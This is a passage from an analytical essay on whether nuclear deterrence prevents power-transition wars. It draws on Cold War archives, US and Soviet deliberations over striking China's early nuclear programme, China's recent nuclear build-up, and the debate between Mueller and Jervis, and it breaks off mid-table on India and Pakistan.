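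The evidence is still limited. Kaplan relied heavily on interviews conducted years later, and Kennedy never had to decide on the plan because Khrushchev let his deadline lapse. Europe's exposure to shorter-range missiles would have been an argument against the plan even if no Soviet weapon could have reached America.

### Cuba, 1962

In August 1962 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee still judged that a general war in 1965 would leave the United States with a net advantage, whichever side struck first. Two months later American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, counts the Cuban and Berlin crises among the times when the superpowers came very close to nuclear war.

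The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba was a small, fast shift in power. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory but many that could reach it from Cuba, so in a matter of weeks it was improving its ability to strike or retaliate. The Joint Chiefs recommended bombing the sites and invading the island before the missiles were ready, which would have been a limited preventive attack. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

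On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy wondered aloud what difference the missiles made, since the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". His adviser McGeorge Bundy gave this attitude its best-known expression in a 1969 article, where he wrote that any real political leader would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one city of his own country as a catastrophic blunder. In 1982 Bundy and five other members of the administration said that nuclear superiority had not been critical to the outcome. Nitze disagreed and thought that American superiority, both nuclear and local, had made Khrushchev back down. The United States had both nuclear superiority and overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, so their effects cannot be separated in this case.

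Kennedy's behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis does not fit the idea that any risk of nuclear war restrains leaders. According to Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war somewhere between one in three and even. If some chance of retaliation were enough to deter a leader, he should have accepted the missiles. He ran the risk anyway, probably because he believed that accepting them would invite a worse challenge over Berlin. A small chance of retaliation seems to have been enough to stop him from choosing nuclear war, but a large one did not stop him from taking steps that might have led to it. This matches Schelling's description of competition in risk-taking. It is also consistent with Gilpin's worry that a hegemonic war could grow out of a smaller confrontation.

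### The 1963 briefing

In 1963 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee compared a series of wars, one for each year from 1964 to 1968. The analysts ran every war twice, with a different side striking first each time. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) gives these results for 1964:

| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons delivered on the United States | 409 | 108 |
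| Explosive power (megatons) | 2,584 | 662 |
| American deaths | 93 million | 63 million |

In the analysts' estimates, an American first strike reduced the number of Soviet weapons that landed by about three-quarters but reduced American deaths by only about a third. The surviving weapons averaged about six megatons each, some 400 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The analysts assumed that Moscow would retaliate against cities, and that the first few dozen weapons would destroy the largest cities. They estimated about 140 million Soviet deaths whichever side struck first.

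The analysts assumed that the United States knew the locations of at least 90 percent of Soviet intercontinental missile sites, and that the Soviet Union would have no radar warning of a missile attack before 1966. These assumptions favoured the attacker, but the analysts also assumed that both sides' forces had been on high alert for days before the attack, with 90 percent of Soviet heavy bombers ready. A surprise attack in peacetime might have caught more of the bombers on the ground, so the figures do not quite prove that retaliation was always assured.

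Kennedy discussed the findings with the National Security Council on 12 September. He asked whether the losses would be unacceptable to political leaders even if the United States attacked first, and General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, said they would be. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. Johnson thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men controlled governments. Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far.

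A year earlier the same subcommittee had told Kennedy that the United States would come out ahead. The conclusion changed partly because the Soviet force had grown, and partly because the question had shifted from which side would be stronger after a war to how many Americans would die. A larger arsenal keeps a country ahead in relative strength long after it stops limiting that country's own deaths, which were what Kennedy cared about.

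### Counterforce after parity

Neither government stopped at having enough survivable weapons to retaliate, as both could have if Kennedy's stalemate had settled matters. Although the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s capped the number of launchers, the United States kept building more accurate missiles and improving its intelligence about Soviet forces. Its war plan kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. Francis Gavin argues in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) that Washington accepted equal numbers reluctantly, when Vietnam had made military spending unpopular, and then sought an advantage in quality. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) describes American policy over the whole Cold War as a continuous search for superiority.

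The most surprising evidence comes from *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), in which Austin Long and Brendan Green found that the United States had spent enormous sums on locating Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, with considerable success. The standard view had been that these weapons permanently secured the ability to retaliate. The US Navy used seabed listening arrays and quiet attack submarines to follow Soviet missile submarines, and US intelligence agencies worked on tracking mobile launchers on land. In a second article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Long examined Soviet reactions and found that leaders in Moscow were "uncertain they could indefinitely maintain a secure second strike".

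Soviet leaders were slow to accept mutual vulnerability. According to Milne, the Soviet government made no systematic estimates of the effects of nuclear war until the 1960s, and its estimates after that understated the damage. The armed forces and defence industry had a stake in the idea that more weapons would make a war survivable. Officials who thought otherwise gained influence only in the 1980s.

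This evidence counts against the broad theory of the nuclear revolution, which covers much more than war. The theory predicts that a state with a secure second strike should see no point in superiority, give up on defences and worry less about its rivals. Gavin finds that American policy contradicted nearly all of these predictions. He also points out that the United States hardly needed nuclear weapons to prevent its own conquest and needed them mainly to protect distant allies. A promise to risk nuclear war for Berlin is more credible if the president expects to lose fewer cities. Damage limitation could therefore be worth paying for even if no president would ever have started a war because of it.

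The narrow claim about hegemonic war can hold even if states keep competing. Kennedy reached his conclusion about stalemate while his government was building hundreds of new missiles. Gavin concedes the claim almost entirely. He calls it a correct and profound insight that hardly any political aim was worth a thermonuclear war, and he considers the theory a powerful way to understand why great-power war disappeared. Green and Long likewise dispute the idea that mutual vulnerability was easy to secure and ended the rivalry, but they do not argue that either government came to see a major war as acceptable.

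Their evidence weakens one version of the narrow claim. If Soviet leaders were unsure in the early 1980s that their forces could survive, retaliation was less assured in the second half of the Cold War than most theorists believed, yet the peace held. Perhaps American leaders were deterred simply by doubt that they could find every Soviet submarine. But no record has emerged of a president in those years who wanted to attack and decided against it because he might miss some submarines. And if John Mueller is right that Soviet leaders never wanted a major war, only the United States needed deterring, and it had ruled out preventive war as a matter of policy in January 1955.

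## Archival and recent evidence on China's rise

China's rise provides two tests of whether nuclear deterrence prevents power transition wars. In the 1960s, first the United States and then the Soviet Union considered destroying China's nuclear programme while China had little or no ability to retaliate. Since about 1990, China's economy has grown from a small fraction of the size of America's to its equal by some measures. For most of that time, Beijing kept a nuclear force so small that an attacker could have hoped to destroy it.

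### Washington considers a strike, 1963 and 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Another remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out China's nuclear plants. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified records to trace how far Kennedy's officials pursued the idea.

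The Kennedy administration first sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. A Pentagon official had already drafted a plan whose last step was joint American and Soviet air strikes. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

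At the end of July 1963, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December needed so many sorties that they proposed looking at a nuclear attack as well. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier.

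In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, compared four ways of attacking:

| Option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | Destroying the plants completely would take too many sorties |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the means, and Washington could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | There were no such agents |
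| A 100-man team from Taiwan, dropped by air | It could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

He thought even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and much of the world would see the attack as unprovoked.

Johnson also thought there was little to gain. In a longer study the previous October, he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. China wanted nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its own territory, and it would probably stay cautious because the United States could destroy them. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

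On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack it alone and unprovoked, though they would reconsider if the two countries were already fighting. Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador dismissed a last American suggestion of joint action, and on 16 October China exploded its first bomb. Johnson was then campaigning as the peace candidate in a presidential election less than three weeks away.

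The planner had also warned, correctly, that Washington might not know where all the targets were. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought the reactor for it was at Baotou. China instead used uranium, which it had enriched at a plant in Lanzhou that Johnson himself had said might be impossible to complete. Saboteurs who destroyed only the Baotou site would not have prevented the test.

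Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain the decision, because China had no bomb. The Soviet arsenal may have given China some protection. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had written that Soviet cooperation could decide whether air strikes led to escalation or made China back down quickly. But the strongest influence seems to have been the judgement that the shift in power would be small. Robert Johnson's study in effect treated China as the less dangerous case in the bargaining example, where a rival's force protects it but does not help it expand. The debate was also about a weapon and its political effect in Asia. Nobody proposed stopping the Chinese economy from overtaking the American one, a prospect that would have seemed absurd in 1964.

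Pressure for an attack fell after the test, as the possession version of the nuclear claim predicts, and in January 1965 a presidential committee did not take up the idea. But the president had decided against an attack a month before the test, and afterwards China still could not reach the United States with nuclear weapons. Some officials also remained interested in an attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the Chinese plants would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, joined other navy officials in proposing to sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage.

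### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Michael Gerson's 2010 study for CNA, a research organisation with roots in the US Navy, gives a detailed account of the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis. China and the Soviet Union had fallen out over ideology and territory, and between 1965 and 1969 the Soviet Union roughly doubled its divisions near the border. In 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries, which led Chinese leaders to wonder whether it would invade China next.

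On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed 31 of them. Mao apparently meant the attack as a warning. The Soviet army struck back on 15 March with rocket artillery, and Soviet radio began broadcasting nuclear threats in Mandarin. When Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him.

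In June Soviet bombers moved east and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed a Chinese unit at Tielieketi, near Kazakhstan. CNA's study gives 38 dead, while the Stimson Center report *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) gives 28. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Moscow put similar questions to foreign communist parties.

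American intelligence estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack might well have destroyed. Mao had said the year before that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power. After the director of the CIA told reporters on 27 August about the Soviet soundings, Beijing ordered mass evacuation plans and told city dwellers to dig shelters. Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport on 11 September. In October the Chinese leadership, still fearing a surprise attack, left the capital and put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in their history. Border talks began later that month.

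Moscow may never have meant to attack China. CNA's study found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and it treats their threats mainly as a way of forcing Beijing to negotiate. If so, they did not need to be deterred. They may have considered a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites more seriously.

If Soviet leaders were tempted to attack, the most likely restraint was China's army. Zhou warned Kosygin that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as the start of a war and fight to the end. China had about 59 divisions near the border. They were lightly armed, but they were backed by some 700 million people and could reach the Trans-Siberian Railway. In the best-known account of the debate in Moscow, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons against China, while the general Nikolai Ogarkov objected that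 a few bombs would not destroy so large a country. That account comes from the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected. Preble and Ruiz also cite Ogarkov's words, but they take them from CNA's study, so Shevchenko is still the only witness.

Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation is a weaker explanation for Soviet restraint, though a possible one. American analysts thought Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. But most Soviet military specialists apparently did not fear a Chinese nuclear reprisal, so the Americans may have attributed to Moscow a fear they would have had in its position. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Washington had threatened to hit more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow attacked. The available archives do not support this claim. They show that Nixon's advisers settled on neutrality, though Henry Kissinger, his national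 security adviser, wanted to lean towards China.

Scholars also disagree about whether the Soviet threats worked. Matthew Kroenig argues that the Soviet Union used its nuclear superiority to force a weaker China to back down. Preble and Ruiz, who oppose American efforts to regain nuclear superiority, reply that Moscow got talks but no territory, and that the border remained unsettled for more than two decades. Both readings fit the facts, since China agreed to talks it had been refusing but then conceded very little.

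The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 gives little support to the idea that merely having nuclear weapons protects a country. China's weapons were a large part of the reason to attack it. If anything deterred Moscow, it was probably the prospect of a long land war, which the United States, separated from China by an ocean, would have had much less reason to fear. China was also poor and in political turmoil, and was not about to overtake either superpower.

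### How far China has caught up

China's economic rise is a better match for power transition theory. These figures, from the International Monetary Fund, give the size of China's economy as a share of the American one, rounded to the nearest 5 percent:

| Year | At market exchange rates | At purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5% | 20% |
| 2010 | 40% | 80% |
| 2021 | 75% | 120% |
| 2025 | 65% | 135% |

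Purchasing power parity adjusts for the fact that the same money buys more in China, so it is the better guide to what a government can get from its own shipyards and missile factories and what it costs to pay soldiers. Market exchange rates are more useful for estimating what a country can buy abroad.

Whether China has reached parity with the United States depends on how output is measured. By purchasing power, China reached 80 percent of US output, the threshold for parity, around 2010 and overtook the United States a few years later. At market exchange rates it has never reached 80 percent, and its output has fallen relative to that of the United States since 2021. Neither measure accounts for population, and China has about four times as many people to support, so less of its output is left for competing abroad.

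Measures of military power are also mixed. A Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (December 2026). The United States still has far more nuclear weapons than China, along with allies across Asia and Europe and a large lead in computing capacity.

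If GDP is measured at market exchange rates, the dangerous period hasn't started. Even if it started in 2010, the peace since then is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent power transition wars. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, an overtaking had an even chance of leading to war at some point over 30 years, roughly the record in Organski and Kugler's table of pre-1945 cases. The first 16 years would then pass without war about 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if nuclear weapons made war impossible.

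There is also little sign that Washington wanted to stop China's growth by force. For two decades after the Cold War, American governments encouraged that growth and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The relevant archives are mostly closed, so evidence of a debate like Eisenhower's may still emerge. But on the public record, the motive for preventive war seems to have been weak or absent when China was most vulnerable.

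### Four decades with a small force

China's nuclear force was vulnerable to a first strike for decades. Its first missiles able to reach most of the United States entered service in the early 1980s, and until the mid-2000s it had only about twenty of them. They used liquid fuel and were based at fixed sites, and China stored their warheads separately. Its one missile submarine apparently never went on a deterrent patrol. China had pledged after its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its nuclear strategy depended on some of its weapons surviving an attack.

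Chinese leaders seem to have accepted that risk because an attacker could not be certain of success. If the United States had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of twenty missiles, at least one would survive 64 percent of the time, far above the 8 percent threshold in the earlier bargaining example. Even a crude force might therefore have been enough to deter an attack, provided the attacker doubted its intelligence and believed that China would fire any surviving missiles.

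It is less clear that American planners thought this way. Burr and Richelson note that from the late 1960s officials justified missile defences by pointing to the Chinese missiles they expected in the 1970s. These officials were trying to avoid vulnerability before it began. In 2006 Lieber and Press argued that the United States had achieved nuclear primacy or was about to, which Preble and Ruiz describe as an observation rather than a recommendation. But in 2012 a State Department advisory board advised treating mutual vulnerability with China as a fact of life.

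No US administration has formally acknowledged mutual nuclear vulnerability with China, partly because allies such as Japan might then doubt American protection. In practice, the Pentagon's missile defence reviews of 2019 and 2022 both relied on deterrence rather than interceptors to deal with China's long-range missiles, although the Golden Dome programme now aims to defend against them. The Pentagon's annual report on China at the end of 2025 went further in its description, though not in its policy. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that it called China's build-up "historic" and the American homeland increasingly vulnerable.

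For decades, American leaders acted as though they did not want to test China's small nuclear force, while their planners kept trying to reduce the damage it could do. This is consistent with the claim that some chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but it is equally consistent with the leaders having had no wish to attack China anyway.

### The build-up since 2020

China's nuclear force is no longer small. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The American stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, roughly six times China's, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reports the same Chinese total from the Stockholm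 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but this is not independent confirmation because SIPRI's tables summarise the same researchers' work.

The larger change is in how the weapons might survive:

- **Silos.** In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found three new fields with about 320 silos between them. An attacker would have to aim at every silo that might hold a missile.
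- **Mobile missiles.** China has expanded its force of truck-mounted intercontinental missiles and fielded many more DF-26s, a shorter-range type that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
- **Submarines.** The Pentagon believes that all of China's missile submarines now carry the JL-3, which has a longer range than the JL-2. From waters near China the JL-2 could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the American mainland.
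- **Warning.** China is building radars and satellites to detect incoming missiles, and the Pentagon thinks it wants to be able to launch before they land.

Nearly all of China's warheads are probably still in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026. President Xi Jinping has also removed several leaders of the missile force, which makes it less likely that he would give the force warheads in peacetime. Keeping warheads in storage reduces the risk of an accidental launch, but China would need time to get its missiles ready.

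The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but past American forecasts have been unreliable. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which was far too high, while more recent forecasts were too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing stocks of fissile material could support about 1,000 warheads, and that adding more than 1,000 by 2035 would require new production.

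Some American officials believe that China wants its nuclear arsenal to match or even exceed that of the United States. The numbers alone don't support this yet. The Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would still be less than half of today's American stockpile, and its last three reports have left that projection out. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes Beijing as saying that it "never has and never will" join a nuclear arms race. That is hard to take at face value because the government has barely acknowledged its new silos.

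Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues more convincingly, from Chinese sources, that Chinese leaders have always sized their nuclear force according to who they thought the main enemy was. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. Now they are planning against the United States, which has better sensors, more accurate weapons and missile defences, so China needs a much larger force to meet its old aim of being able to retaliate.

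A third possibility is that China wants a nuclear shield behind which it could fight a conventional war. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons add little to a threat against American cities but could be useful in a regional war. The silos, submarines and warning systems fit any of these purposes. A force that can survive an American attack is a better deterrent and a better shield, and China's leaders may want both.

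In the bargaining models, the purpose of China's nuclear force matters more than its size. If Washington expects a secure force to help China expand as well as protect itself, the most dangerous years are the last ones before the force becomes secure. That period may be ending about now.

### Taiwan

The two expectations conflict over Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has long been deliberately vague about whether it would fight for the island. Waltz argued that the defender usually cares more, but the two governments would disagree about which of them was the defender. Beijing would say it was defending its own territory, and Washington would say it was resisting an invasion.

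An American nuclear threat on Taiwan's behalf is also less believable than it was in the 1950s, when the United States had little fear of Chinese retaliation and stationed nuclear weapons on the island. American threats in that period helped persuade Mao to build a bomb. Now that China can retaliate, its leaders might conclude that Washington would stay out of a war, or at least keep it conventional. American leaders might make the same calculation about China. If both sides are confident of this, a conventional war becomes more likely, as in Kroenig and Trager's model.

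A Chinese leader who thought that losing Taiwan for good would bring down the Communist Party might also be one of the highly motivated adversaries for whom Jervis made an exception.

A war could also threaten China's nuclear forces. To protect ships and bases, American commanders would want to destroy Chinese missile launchers and the radars and communications that support them. Some of those launchers would be nuclear-capable DF-26s, and Chinese leaders might mistake an attack on them for the start of a disarming strike. In 1969 Chinese leaders suspected that an aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators was cover for an attack, and they would have far better grounds for suspicion if American missiles were landing on the mainland.

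A war that began over Taiwan could end up deciding who leads in Asia, which is close to Gilpin's account of how hegemonic wars start. Even if neither side used a nuclear weapon, a long war between the two strongest states would contradict the claim that assured retaliation prevents major wars between them. China has not invaded Taiwan so far, but this is poor evidence for the claim, because for most of the time since 1949 China lacked the ships and aircraft to attempt an invasion.

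## Explanations of the great-power peace that do not rely on the bomb

American officials rejected preventive war in 1950 mainly because they expected a long conventional war for Europe to follow, and left China's bomb programme alone in 1964 mainly because they thought a Chinese bomb would change little. Perhaps reasons like these would have kept the great powers at peace even without nuclear weapons. No one can test this directly, but the rival explanations predict different things about other pairs of states and other periods, and a few cases help to distinguish between them.

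### Mueller's case for an irrelevant bomb

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that four things would have discouraged a third world war even without the bomb.

One explanation was the memory of the Second World War. It killed some 50 million people, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, and Mueller thought few people who had lived through it would consider repeating it. He compared a conventional world war to jumping from the 5th floor and a nuclear one to jumping from the 50th. The higher jump is more terrifying, but anyone reasonably content with life avoids both. The First World War was also horrifying, yet it did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that it had turned most of Europe against war. Hitler met reluctance at every level in Germany, and Mussolini wanted only a small war. Japan, which the First World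 War had barely touched, was the only country where willingness to risk a big war was fairly widespread.

Mueller argues that the second restraint on war was the superpowers' contentment. After 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started another world war, and each comfortably dominated its own sphere.

The third was Soviet doctrine, which favoured subversion, revolution and local uprisings over Hitler's kind of conquest. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that communists should use any means against capitalism "excluding war". He wrote this well into the nuclear age, so it cannot show what Moscow would have done without the bomb. Soviet conduct before 1945 is slightly better evidence. The Soviet Union attacked its neighbours, but it picked weak ones, such as Finland in 1939.

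The last restraint was fear that any clash would grow into a long war against American industry. With 8 million of its ablest men out of the labour market, the United States had raised industrial production by 15 percent a year, and before the end of 1943 it was closing some munitions plants because it had made so many munitions. Soviet leaders had seen this output at first hand, since the United States had sent them about 410,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives, 16 million pairs of boots and enough food to give every Soviet soldier half a pound a day. Mueller quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who judged that Stalin regarded production figures as "a direct indicator of a given country's power". Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising across the ocean and coming back, as the Americans had against Japan.

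Mueller thought the Korean War had reinforced this fear. Stalin at least acquiesced in North Korea's attack in 1950, despite the vast American lead in atomic weapons. American troops rushed to defend a country that the United States had called peripheral, and the Soviets tried no more probes of that kind. The Americans learned a similar lesson when their advance into North Korea brought China into the war.

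The American archives support part of this argument. Mueller notes that General Omar Bradley called preventive war folly because the Soviet Union would respond by attacking Western Europe, and NSC 68 gave much the same reason. The Soviet side is more speculative, because Ulam inferred Stalin's views from his career, and Mueller cites no document in which Stalin gave American production as his reason for leaving Western Europe alone.

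Even if Mueller is right about the Cold War, his argument may not cover a power transition. It depends on both leading states being satisfied, whereas power transition theory is about a dissatisfied rising power. He accepted that nuclear weapons might help if a reckless leader took over a major power, but he thought this had never come close to happening. Memory of the Second World War is also fading, and neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping had been born when it ended. If that memory kept the peace, the danger should grow as the wartime generation dies out, but this should make little difference if peace depended on fear of nuclear retaliation.

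### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis replied to Mueller in the same issue with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. He agreed that states now had less to gain from war and that Hitler had been exceptional. But he thought Mueller had exaggerated how well conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones, which differ from them in how much they destroy, whom they hurt and how fast they work.

Jervis observed that most people in the defeated Axis countries survived World War II and that many later prospered. It is far from clear that a society could rebuild at all after a nuclear war.

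His second point matters most for hegemonic war. A conventional war can leave a winner strong enough to set the rules of the system, but the winner of a nuclear war would probably wish it had made concessions instead. The Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it but not the winners, and Jervis suggested that the Soviet Union might have considered the war worth its enormous losses because of the power and prestige it gained.

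The third difference is speed. A conventional war takes a long time to do its worst damage, and either government can offer terms in the meantime. Nuclear missiles could do more damage within hours, so leaders cannot rely on having time to stop. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy remarked that "there is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word" after hearing that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union.

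Jervis also doubted that satisfied states are safe from each other, since measures that make one more secure can make the other less so. Nuclear weapons reduce this danger because neither side can see all-out war as a path to security. But he conceded that even if both states had secure second-strike forces, there might not be peace if one of them found the existing order intolerable.

### When a leader expects a short war

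Fear of a long war restrains only leaders who expect one. Jervis cited Germany's victories in 1939 and 1940 and Israel's in 1967 as evidence that conventional wars are not always wars of attrition. He added that for many years most American officials believed the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. If Soviet forces had driven the United States off the continent, it might have made peace rather than fight its way back as it had in the Second World War.

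Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 supports both men's arguments. American industry wore Japan down, as Mueller's argument would predict, but it had failed to deter the attack. Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was far larger than theirs. They attacked anyway because they thought the alternative was to abandon their empire, and they hoped the Americans would lose the will to fight. Mueller could reply that nobody had yet seen American industry at full wartime production in 1941, whereas Stalin had seen it by the end of the war.

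Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a more recent example. The lesson of 1945 did not deter Russia's leaders because they did not think it applied. Their forces advanced on Kyiv as though the government would fall within days, but the war lasted for years.

Hope for a short war does less to weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that wins quickly on the battlefield still faces the loser's missiles. However, a leader who believed that a first strike would destroy every enemy missile would still be hoping for a short war.

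### Preponderance, trade and distance

A second group of explanations concerns the rivals' circumstances rather than their fear of war. In their theory of power preponderance, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that potential rivals do not try to counterbalance the United States because its lead and geography discourage them. If this explains the peace, the danger of war should grow as the American lead shrinks, regardless of the rivals' nuclear weapons. A shrinking lead should matter much less if the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps the peace.

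The Cold War is a poor test for choosing between these two explanations, because the Soviet economy never came close to the American one in size. If China clearly overtakes the United States, remains dissatisfied and still avoids war, American preponderance will not explain that peace.

Preponderance also does not explain why the dominant power would hold back. It explains why a weaker state would not attack, but a dominant power with a large lead may be tempted to attack before it loses that lead. Nuclear weapons could partly explain its restraint. Craig (2009) argued in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* that adding the logic of the nuclear revolution would strengthen the theory considerably.

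Trade is another possible reason for peace, because a state that can buy what it needs has less reason to seize it. If this is right, close trading partners should tend to stay at peace whether or not they have nuclear weapons, and war should be more likely between states that hardly trade. But the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war while trading very little, and Germany went to war in 1914 with Britain, its largest export market. Trade is therefore a poor explanation for the Cold War peace, though it may matter more between the United States and China.

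The value of conquest may have fallen too. When wealth lies in skills and companies rather than in land and mines, an invader captures less of it. Mueller used the example of Canada, which the United States could overrun at any time. American leaders have no reason to do so, because an invasion would disrupt a profitable relationship and leave them governing a vast country full of "sullen and uncooperative inhabitants". He also counted the wars since 1945 among the world's 48 wealthiest countries and found only minor ones, such as the Falklands War of 1982. France and Germany, which had fought three major wars in 70 years, stopped even preparing to fight each other, although West Germany never had nuclear weapons of its own.

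This is good evidence that peace does not always need the bomb, but many of those countries were American allies under American nuclear protection. The war in Ukraine also shows that conquest still has some appeal. Russia invaded a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons, while Russia and NATO avoided direct war even as NATO countries armed Ukraine. A general decline in the value of conquest would not produce that difference, but nuclear deterrence would, although NATO's conventional strength may also have discouraged Russia.

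The third circumstance is distance. An army that has to cross an ocean is hard to land and supply, so leading states on different continents should fight less often than neighbours, with or without nuclear weapons. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, as this predicts, but Japan and the United States fought the Pacific War across the widest ocean. Distance also explains little about Cold War Europe, where American and Soviet troops were stationed close to each other, or about 1969, when the Soviet Union and China stopped short of a major war despite sharing a long land border. Over Taiwan, distance helps China much more than the United States, because the island is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast and thousands of miles from California.

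### Small wars between nuclear-armed states

If fear of nuclear war prevents large wars, it might also make small ones seem safer. This is the stability-instability paradox, which Kroenig and Trager modelled and Jervis traces to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. When neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed, a threat to do so over a minor attack is hard to believe. A state may then attack on a small scale, confident that its enemy will not escalate far.

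Suppose a government values seizing a mountain ridge at 1 unit and would lose 50 units in a nuclear war. Attacking the ridge is worthwhile if the chance of escalation to nuclear war is below 2 percent. Marching on the enemy's capital might gain 10 units, but if it carried a 40 percent chance of nuclear war, the expected loss would be 20. The same government could rationally attack the ridge and leave the capital alone. If it thought that even the fight for the ridge had a 5 percent chance of escalating, it would not attempt that either. The paradox therefore depends on leaders being confident that they can control escalation, whereas Schelling's kind of deterrence works because they cannot be sure they can.

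India and Pakistan are the main test case. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. In July, under American pressure, Pakistan agreed to withdraw.

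Pakistan also sent forces into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, and India responded by invading Pakistan towards Lahore. The contrast with 1999 suggests that nuclear weapons did not prevent the provocation that year but may have limited India's response. But India had another reason for restraint, since staying on its own side of the Line of Control helped it win foreign support.

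Since then India has responded more forcefully to attacks that it blames on Pakistan:

| Year | Attack | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Raids across the Line of Control |
| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitaries at Pulwama | An air strike at Balakot, beyond Kashmir |
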